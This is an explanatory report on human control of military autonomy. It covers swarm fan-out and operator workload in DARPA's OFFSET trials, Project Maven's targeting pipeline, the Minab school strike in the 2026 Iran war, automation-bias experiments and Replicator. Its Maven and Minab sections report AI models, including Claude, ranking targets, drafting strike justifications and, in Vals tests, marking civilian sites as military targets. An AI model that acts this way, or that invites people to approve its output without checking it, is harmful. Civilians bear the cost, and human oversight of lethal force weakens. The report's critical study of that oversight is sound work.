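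## Swarm experiments and how many machines one person can direct, 2016–2024

Most of the argument in Geneva was about one person controlling one weapon. In a swarm, one person directs a group of many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another. It takes time to learn why a particular object has come up as a target, and someone directing a hundred vehicles has little time for each. The Pentagon's best-known swarm experiments, from 2016 to 2021, showed how one person can keep many small vehicles moving, but did not test whether that person could also judge what the vehicles should attack.

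### How a person directs a swarm

A remote pilot steers one aircraft, watches its camera and corrects its course, so a second aircraft usually needs a second pilot. A swarm operator instead sets a goal, an area and some limits, such as searching six streets, staying below 100 metres and returning within 15 minutes. Software on the vehicles divides up the work, so the operator does not need to know which drone is searching which street. In one common method, the drones exchange messages about their positions, batteries and sensors. Each calculates how much time or energy it would need to search a given street and sends the others that figure as a bid, and the lowest bidder takes the street. If a drone crashes, the others bid for the streets it had not reached.

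In October 2016, in an early large test of drone swarms, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had first designed the small drone. The Department of Defense said the drones made decisions collectively, changed formation and adapted to losses. William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, said the swarm had no leader because every drone communicated with every other. According to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, the operator gave the swarm a mission and could predict its general behaviour, although the drones could change direction themselves.

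The announcement included no figures for the operator's workload or mistakes and no description of targets or weapons. Roper also said that humans would always be in the loop in the Pentagon's future battle network, but this was a statement of intent, because the test as described included no strikes for a person to approve.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. The formula is:

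fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. Fan-out is 90/10 + 1, or ten drones. The operator spends 10 seconds on each and returns to the first just as it needs help again. A drone that needs constant steering has a neglect time close to zero, so fan-out is about one.

Ten drones is an upper limit, because directing that many would keep this operator busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. This operator would reach 70 per cent with seven drones.

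The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice, a drone may wait because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time. If each drone in the example waits eight seconds on average, fan-out falls from ten to six (90 ÷ 18 + 1).

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could control by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in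 improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that advice meant to save operators' attention can take up more of it.

An operator's trust in the machine also affects fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who do not trust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time however capable it is. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long a robot can actually operate by itself and how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out. The further the person's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further actual fan-out fell below its limit.

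The formula suits independent robots better than swarms. Vehicles in a swarm block one another's paths, and a new order can disrupt a formation that is still adjusting to the last one, so leaving a swarm alone sometimes helps. The more basic problem is that an operator who gives each of 100 drones 10 seconds of attention in turn must leave each one to work alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. The small aircraft in the Pentagon's largest swarm trials flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery.

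Swarm designers get around this by letting an operator give one order to a whole group. *Scale-invariant* commands are meant to work the same way for any number of vehicles, so ideally an order to search a district takes no longer to give to 80 drones than to eight. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes one method, in which vehicles spread themselves over an area without a central controller.

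### OFFSET

DARPA tested such group orders in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. The programme began in 2017 and held six field experiments, the last at Fort Campbell on the Kentucky–Tennessee border in November 2021, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). OFFSET aimed to let infantry units use swarms of 250 or more drones in cities, Steinquest reported for the Army in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (2021). Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team. Before the last experiment, the defence publisher Janes reported that both would try to have one operator control more than 200 air and ground vehicles.

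*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how Raytheon BBN's swarm worked. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand and divided it into phases. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a three-dimensional model of the training town, and started each phase by pressing a virtual button. As reports came in, the commander could add orders, called "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building. Unlike Perdix, the swarm had a central program, the dispatcher, which then chose nearby vehicles with the right cameras or other equipment. Each vehicle planned its own route, and a mobile-phone network carried the swarm's orders and reports.

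The commander could also choose particular vehicles for a task, which gave more control but took longer. When vehicles blocked one another, they first tried to find a way out on their own. If that failed, the commander could "nudge" them. A nudged aircraft, for example, would climb and then plan a new route.

Other people supported the single commander by changing batteries, watching for safety hazards and running the dispatcher, and a team leader sent the commander requests by radio. Another OFFSET team's account, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), lists five human roles. That team's swarm commander followed the situation on a screen but did not command the vehicles directly. A swarm operator turned the mission plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and could take charge of individual vehicles.

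### The workload study

Adams and colleagues measured how hard the Raytheon BBN team's two commanders worked during 12 shifts of the final exercise. Rain forced four shifts into a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only simulated vehicles. The other eight took place at the training site with 27 to 140 real vehicles assigned, and most of those shifts also included simulated vehicles.

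A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate mental, physical, speech and hearing workload. It combined these estimates with a value for visual workload to produce a score from 0 to 100, updated every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

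The scores averaged about 47. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload, or 3.1 per cent (the paper gives 3.2), and none showed underload. Overload appeared in 4.8 per cent of one commander's estimates and 1.7 per cent of the other's. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds, and that the commanders completed their missions despite periods of overload.

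The averages hide large differences between shifts, and these did not follow the number of vehicles:

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles assigned | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, second measured shift, indoors | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13th | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16th, visitors' day | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, midday | At different times, 125 simulated, or 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
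| 18th, afternoon, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | None for the one commander measured |

On visitors' day the team wanted every vehicle out at once, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed that the commander was overloaded. The commander was clearing blocked vehicles and writing new orders instead of waiting for the swarm to resolve the problems itself. The longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when almost no vehicles were moving. The mobile network kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue orders to simulated vehicles through a system that did not respond properly.

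The commanders' accounts also suggest that losing automation was a major cause of strain. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic choice of vehicles and had to pick each one by hand. At one point the commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people standing near the real ones. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. Both commanders also found it tiring to talk to colleagues outside the headset.

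A single commander reached the headline figure of 100 vehicles only when simulated ones were included. On visitors' day the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The total reached 103 only after the team added simulated vehicles, and it counts every vehicle used during the shift rather than the number active at once. The next day one commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated. In the last shift, which had the most real vehicles, two commanders divided the work and sent out 110 vehicles. The results therefore support one person supervising several dozen real vehicles, or about a hundred if simulations count, but not the 200 the companies hoped for.

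The workload measure also had weaknesses. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so soldiers with a few weeks' training might find it harder to use. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual score came from a model of one person supervising a single drone, even though one commander considered visual work the largest part of the job. Stress probably inflated the physical scores by raising the commanders' heart rates. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, lower than the software's estimate. Most importantly, the scores measured effort, not the quality of the commanders' decisions.

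Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, later tested what happens when a swarm suddenly grows or shrinks, as OFFSET's swarms did when simulated enemies disabled vehicles. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. Changes of two drones made little difference to accuracy, but after a small reduction people tended to report at least as much workload as when the swarm had been the smaller size all along. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones or more. The experiment tested only watching, and Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most of that. In real missions operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

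### From control of movement to control of force

OFFSET also simplified how vehicles identified targets. DARPA placed square printed codes, similar to QR codes, around the town to stand for civilians, enemies, explosives and high-value targets. A vehicle read the code, looked up its meaning in a table and responded as the scenario required. To "neutralise" an enemy, a vehicle with the right simulated payload had to come within Bluetooth range, and some targets required several vehicles at once.

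The commanders sent vehicles after these targets, which is part of the work of an attack, but they did not have to decide whether a blurred figure was holding a rifle, whether an enemy was surrendering, or how many civilians were in the next room. None of the tasks that Adams and colleagues describe required the commanders to authorise lethal force. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable target recognition would add to the commander's workload. This gap in the evidence matters in practice because the Pentagon has since bought swarm software under Replicator, its programme for fielding large numbers of drones, and in 2026 offered a prize for systems to command swarms.

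Approving a swarm's strike requests could take more time than one person has. If a swarm sends 100 requests in ten minutes and a person needs 20 seconds to examine each one, examining them all takes 2,000 seconds. One person has only 600 seconds, so the work needs at least four people, or five if each is to be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. A single person would need more than 33 minutes, and the batteries of OFFSET's small aircraft would run out before then.

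Requiring a person to approve each strike also reduces fan-out. If each drone in the earlier example needs a 20-second strike decision as well as its usual 10 seconds of attention, one person can direct four drones instead of ten. Twenty seconds is optimistic, since the captain of the Vincennes had several minutes to decide about a single aircraft and still got it wrong.

Approving targets in groups saves much of this time. If the software sorts the 100 targets into ten groups of ten, and each group takes 40 seconds, one person can finish in 400 seconds. Each target then gets four seconds of attention instead of 20. That may be enough for ten armoured vehicles in one column, because the person can check their identity, their surroundings and the likely civilian harm together. It is much less likely to be enough if the software has grouped ten similar-looking vehicles from different parts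 of a town.

The chance of an error also grows with the size of the group. If the software identifies each target correctly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a group of ten has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. If one vehicle is wrong, the person has to find it among the other nine and remove it, which uses up some of the time that grouping saved.

Under Directive 3000.09, a swarm can count as semi-autonomous if its operator sends it against a particular column of vehicles, but not if the order is to attack any vehicle of a certain type. An operator short of time has a reason to prefer the broader order, because it requires only one decision no matter how many vehicles appear.

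Another way to save time is to let the machine fire unless somebody objects, which moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically when the simulated rules of engagement allowed it, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action. The experiment measured delays, not whether people vetoed the right strikes. With 100 requests in ten minutes, a new one would arrive every six seconds, and about five would be awaiting a veto at any time. A strike goes ahead if an overworked operator misses the chance to veto it, whereas a strike that requires approval does not happen if the operator misses the request.

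More staff would solve the problem only if they had usable images from the vehicles. OFFSET's teams tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings, where a person would most need to see who was in the room, the vehicles had no link.

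## AI tools that help people choose targets, 2017–2026

Since 2017 the Pentagon has been building software that picks possible targets out of video and satellite images and proposes them to a person. The vehicles in DARPA's swarm trials identified their targets by reading printed codes, which real targets don't carry. The United States has now used this form of the Third Offset's human-machine collaboration in a major war. Most of the published figures concern how fast the software works, and they reveal much less about how carefully people check its proposals.

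### Project Maven, from drone video to artillery

Robert Work created Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Analysts in the campaign against Islamic State could not keep up with the video from drones, so the new team's first task was to field software that would detect and classify objects in the video and send alerts. Work wanted the team to deliver new software in 90-day sprints and report to him monthly. The memorandum does not mention choosing targets or weapons.

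Marine Colonel Drew Cukor led the team. He had joined Work's Third Offset group in 2016 and argued successfully that the strategy should concentrate on AI, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Cukor's team began with 38 classes of object, the Department of Defense reported in 2017. A week into the first combat trials, the software recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. A Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur then worked out each object's coordinates and showed it on a map, so together the two systems provided much of the information needed to select a target.

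Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The project's purpose also changed. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and he found partners in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. Its artillery specialist, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, used the Scarlet Dragon exercises to develop the Maven Smart System, which covers a strike from the first image to the order to fire. Each exercise began with simulations and ended with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. Probasco reports friction with intelligence officials, partly because money they had planned to spend on analysis went to the new purpose.

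### From a sensor to a proposed target

"Maven" now refers both to a Pentagon programme with many AI projects and, loosely, to the Maven Smart System, the platform where people see those projects' results. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses company documents, public demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to reconstruct how the platform works. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Before that, analysts moved between separate terminals and sometimes carried printouts from one to another.

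Suppose a satellite photographs a truck-mounted missile launcher. A computer-vision model, trained on labelled images to recognise launchers, draws a box around the vehicle and labels it. An analyst checks the label and can correct it. The platform then maps the detection alongside any radar, drone video or intercepted signals from the same place, and the analyst judges whether the sources agree.

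Staff then decide whether the launcher is a lawful and valid target and how urgently it needs to be struck. The software lists the aircraft and artillery that could reach it and ranks them by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer chooses one, and the platform sends the request up the chain of command for approval, then sends the order to the unit that will fire. After the strike, analysts examine new images to judge the damage.

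People therefore make every formal decision, from accepting the label to ordering the strike. But if the model misses a launcher, no yellow box appears and staff have no proposal to reject. Staff will also probably look first at the targets the model ranks higher.

Language models have been added to these tools since November 2024, when Palantir and the AI company Anthropic agreed to put Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can find patterns in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. Accounts differ on Claude's role in targeting. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a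 legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

Both can be true if other software or a person nominates the target first. The drafting of legal justifications has received too little attention. Legal review is one of the main checks on a proposed strike, and a lawyer who starts with a finished argument for the strike may have more trouble noticing what the argument omits.

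The best public figures on accuracy suggest that reviewers had many errors to correct. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times later cited. In the same data, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS describes large improvements since then. The figures also measure only object recognition, which is the first step in choosing a target. Maven's measured accuracy was lower than in 2017, but the two tests may have used different objects and conditions, so the software had not necessarily become worse.

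### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of the Maven Smart System's speed comes from Probasco's study. The 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

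Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. They also attended one development exercise, in June 2023, and collected press reports and contract announcements. Many of the interviewees had built the system or sold parts of it. The team studied how the Army and the companies developed the software. Probasco judged it inappropriate to publish details of the system and its use.

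The comparison leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the quality of the decisions, including the number of targets each cell processed, the time each target took and the share of mistakes. It also compares a cell that worked against a real enemy in Iraq with a corps in an exercise. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, although at least 21 companies contributed to the software and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. CSIS later called the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but it was quoting Probasco's passage and had no separate measurement.

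Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared that work and did nothing else, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time. If an analyst and an officer both had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per target. That may be long enough to dismiss a tractor that the software has labelled as a tank, but it is very short for estimating who might be inside a building next to the target.

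An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain on top of that. If the two gains multiply, targeting has become 50 times faster, but CSIS reports no test of either figure.

Probasco gives some evidence of people exercising judgment. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. One soldier said early on that the technology did not work. These users clearly did not accept whatever appeared on the screen. But they were also helping to test a new product, with its engineers in the room and a reason to look for faults, and a watch officer a few nights into a war has neither advantage.

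### From 85 targets to 13,000

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said later that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, describes this as the US military's first public statement that algorithms had helped identify targets for particular strikes.

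American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

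The number of those targets that the software found is less certain. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but does not name the campaign it used for comparison. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of coordinates that day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of suggestions at roughly 1,000.

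Many fixed sites would already have been on Central Command's list. Former military leaders told the news site Semafor that the United States had compiled its target list over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that the AI was mostly designed for unknown or moving targets. The first-day total is a poor measure of how fast software can find new targets because it includes years of earlier work, although the system may well have helped staff sort the list and assign weapons.

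On 9 March, during the war, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network. About 20,000 people used Maven in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS estimates from this claim that Maven has roughly 80,000 users in 2026.

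#### A network of AI agents

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, described them as "an interoperable network of AI agents". An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out several steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Stanley promised commanders better information sooner, with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV. A Pentagon official said in the same report that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. However, the targeting doctrine revised that April states that AI is expected to initiate actions in future.

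Agents could take over more of the work between a detection and an approval. At present, an analyst may open the latest image of a site, read its intelligence file and compare the two. An agent could do this in seconds and give the analyst a summary. This would save time, but the analyst would know only what the summary included. If the agent took both the original entry and the apparent confirmation from the same outdated database, the summary would make one source look like two.

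AI agents could also look for reasons not to strike. Several targeting experts hope agents will automatically check proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person for review.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Other death tolls are higher. The US military opened an investigation in March, and officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon still had not released the report in October, and Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after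 the November elections at the earliest.

Everything public about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from people describing unpublished findings. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command would not comment on whether AI had a role. By September, however, Bloomberg was reporting that investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. IBTimes UK's fuller summary, *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, reported that some Central Command personnel had depended too heavily on the Maven Smart System to select targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

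These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because relying too much on software is a human mistake, and software can process bad data exactly as its makers intended. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the two central failures investigators found were an analyst's missed note and systems that did not exchange information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the target-development platform had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff skipped them to save time.

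Public accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it when it was already on the list, or only displayed it. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an online experiment on how readily people follow a machine's advice. The experiment included about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented city dwellers.

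Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They first had five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. In the ten real rounds they had seven or ten seconds, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. After answering, most received a recommendation from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. In some rounds participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

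People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so the rate was probably higher when it contradicted them. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in training, people followed an AI more readily than a human.

Horowitz and Kahn emphasise that how often people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their background in AI, which they measured with an index combining quiz answers, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with moderate background and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate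 their grasp of it. On this reading, beginners distrusted the AI, people with some knowledge trusted it too readily, and those who knew most were more selective.

The differences are modest, and few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. Participants who got every practice round right changed 18 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Telling participants that the AI had been thoroughly tested raised the share of changed answers by less than two percentage points overall.

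Changing an answer may correct a mistake, so it is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than chance, so following a supposedly expert adviser was reasonable. It is more informative to compare changes that corrected an error with changes that introduced one. Among people who had done poorly in practice and knew least about AI, corrections made up about half of these changes, so the effects of good and bad advice roughly cancelled out. The share was nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most.

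Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a fair substitute for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they see no reason the two groups would do this task differently. Training and the knowledge that a mistake may kill someone are both reasons to expect a difference. Horowitz and Kahn themselves suggest repeating the work with people in national security and with other military tasks.

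The experiment also differed from Maven in that participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. An analyst using the Maven Smart System may see the yellow box as soon as the image appears, and so may never form an independent opinion. The experiment could therefore understate how strongly advice affects people in practice. Its main finding is a concern for Maven because the system's user base may have quadrupled in a year, and many new users are likely to know something about AI but have little experience of its failures.

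The same question applies to language models, which give more fluent advice. In the 2025 medical trial, doctors using GPT-4 did only about as well as the model alone. When the evaluation company Vals tested current models on simulated targeting tasks in 2026, several marked civilian sites such as the Minab school as military targets. Vals tested the models by themselves, and the tests did not show that any of them contributed to the real strike.

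### Judgment or assent

CSIS takes the optimistic view that the Maven Smart System speeds up targeting without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgment. Cukor made the best argument for this view in a March 2026 interview, saying that before such software existed, people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. An analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates between terminals makes fewer copying errors and has more time to think. Software can also detect a change in an image that a tired person would miss.

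The other view is that analysts use the time saved to process more targets. Cukor's proportions, taken literally, mean that an analyst who spent 100 minutes on a target spent 97 gathering data and three analyzing it. If software cuts the gathering to seven minutes, the analyst can spend 93 minutes thinking about that one target, or process ten targets in the same 100 minutes and still give each three minutes of thought. The second choice raises productivity tenfold without improving judgment. If commanders then ask for 20 targets in the same time, the analyst has less than three minutes to think about each.

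Three measurements would show which view is closer to the truth, provided that nobody reads them separately.

| Measurement | If the tool supports judgment | If approval has become assent |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Reviewers reject most wrong proposals and few correct ones | Reviewers reject wrong and correct proposals at much the same low rate |
| Time per target | Doubtful cases get longer, and the time for analysis holds steady as proposals increase | Easy and doubtful cases get the same few seconds, and the time falls as proposals increase |
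| Error rate | People with the tool make fewer errors than people without it and than the tool alone | People with the tool repeat most of the tool's errors |

The share of proposed targets that reviewers reject doesn't show how well they catch errors unless the software's accuracy is also known. Suppose they reject five of every 100 proposals. If the software is correct 60% of the time, as Maven's object recognition reportedly was in 2024, the reviewers have missed at least 35 wrong proposals. If it is correct 99% of the time, at least four of the five rejections were mistakes. An exercise could distinguish these cases by planting false targets among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Scarlet Dragon would suit this test because it already uses practice targets.

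Decision time is also an imperfect measure, because a quick decision can be a good one. An experienced analyst may need only a few seconds to recognise a tank in an open field. It would be worrying if the same analyst spent no longer on a building beside a playground, or if checks became shorter as the queue grew.

The error rate matters most, and it has to cover both harmful strikes and real targets that people missed. It also has to be read with the number of strikes, because a faster process can have a lower error rate and still make more mistakes. If one per cent of 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 mistakes. A slower process that struck 1,300 targets and got two per cent wrong would make 26.

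The Pentagon could probably get the first two measurements from its own records, since the Maven Smart System passes requests for approval through a digital workflow. Errors are harder to count. The system can store damage assessments, but confirming that a missile destroyed the intended building does not establish that the building was a military one. Somebody has to investigate that independently, which has taken months at Minab.

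## Replicator and collaborative combat aircraft, 2023–2026

When Robert Work left the Pentagon in 2017, combat teaming still consisted mostly of speeches and demonstrations. It later received funding through two programmes. Under Replicator, announced in 2023, the Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap drones, which one person might eventually direct in large groups. Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that fly with a crewed fighter and take orders from its pilot. The Air Force has promised that a person will decide every weapon release by a CCA, but officials were much vaguer about human control under Replicator.

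### Answering mass with mass

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* says Replicator was meant to overcome China's biggest advantage, mass, which Hicks described as "More ships. More missiles. More people". She set a goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest.

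"Attritable" systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives three reasons for wanting such systems: they spread combat power over many vehicles instead of a few expensive ones, they make that power harder for an enemy to find and destroy, and they can cost more to shoot down than to build. For example, if a defender uses a $1 million interceptor to destroy a $100,000 drone, the defender has spent ten times as much as the attacker.

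Earlier offsets relied on better weapons to counter the Soviet Union's numerical advantage. Replicator partly aimed to match an opponent's numbers, though Hicks said the United States would also keep its large, expensive ships and aircraft. Its scale was modest compared with the war in Ukraine, which inspired it. Observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap systems a month, a rate at which Replicator's entire two-year target might have lasted only a few weeks.

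The target was also meant to change how the Pentagon worked. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman 2026), an account by Hicks and her former speechwriter, describes a Pentagon that built promising prototypes and then failed to mass-produce them. A small team in her office looked for a goal ambitious enough to fix this. Michael Horowitz, whose office had just rewritten Directive 3000.09, helped them judge whether the services already had enough suitable designs in their budgets. Hicks kept the plan secret so that nobody could weaken it, and announced the target before anyone had chosen the systems.

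### The drones, the money and the software

The Pentagon has named only some of the systems it selected for Replicator. They include the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that circles before diving on a target, and three other drones, the Altius-600, Ghost-X and C-100. It also chose uncrewed boats and, reportedly, the Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle. Small units use the Ghost-X and C-100 mainly for reconnaissance. Replicator therefore included unarmed vehicles as well as weapons, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the unarmed ones. A second effort, Replicator 2, began in September 2024 and focused on defending against small drones.

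Hicks put the cost of the first effort at about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service lists a request to move $300 million from other accounts in fiscal year 2023, $200 million in 2024 appropriations, and a request for $500 million in 2025. The first two sums may overlap, because according to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators took money the Pentagon had offered to move and put it into the 2024 law instead. They also say the published figure for that year was deliberately lower than the real one. The services also had to pay for most of the second group of systems themselves, so total spending is uncertain.

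A mixed fleet of drones is hard to command because an underwater vehicle from one company and an aircraft from another normally come with separate controls, and each needs its own trained operator. The second group of selections therefore emphasised software that would let such a fleet communicate and work together while an enemy tried to disrupt it.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose seven companies for this work in November 2024. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero received contracts for software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of vehicles of different kinds. The other four were to supply the communications linking the vehicles.

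One official said the collaboration software should help systems "create lethal effects" and respond to a changing enemy. That goal goes well beyond DARPA's OFFSET trials, which used printed codes as targets. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still thought swarming would probably need further advances in AI, communications or both. The Pentagon had therefore ordered many of the vehicles before the software to command them as a swarm was ready.

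### Hundreds delivered by the summer of 2025

The Pentagon has not published a full count of deliveries. The Congressional Research Service, citing one former defence official, reports that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. Hicks and Sherman cite what appears to be the same remark, made at a Brookings event that August. The speaker had left the Defense Innovation Unit in June, when the forces had received "hundreds" of systems and had thousands more on contract.

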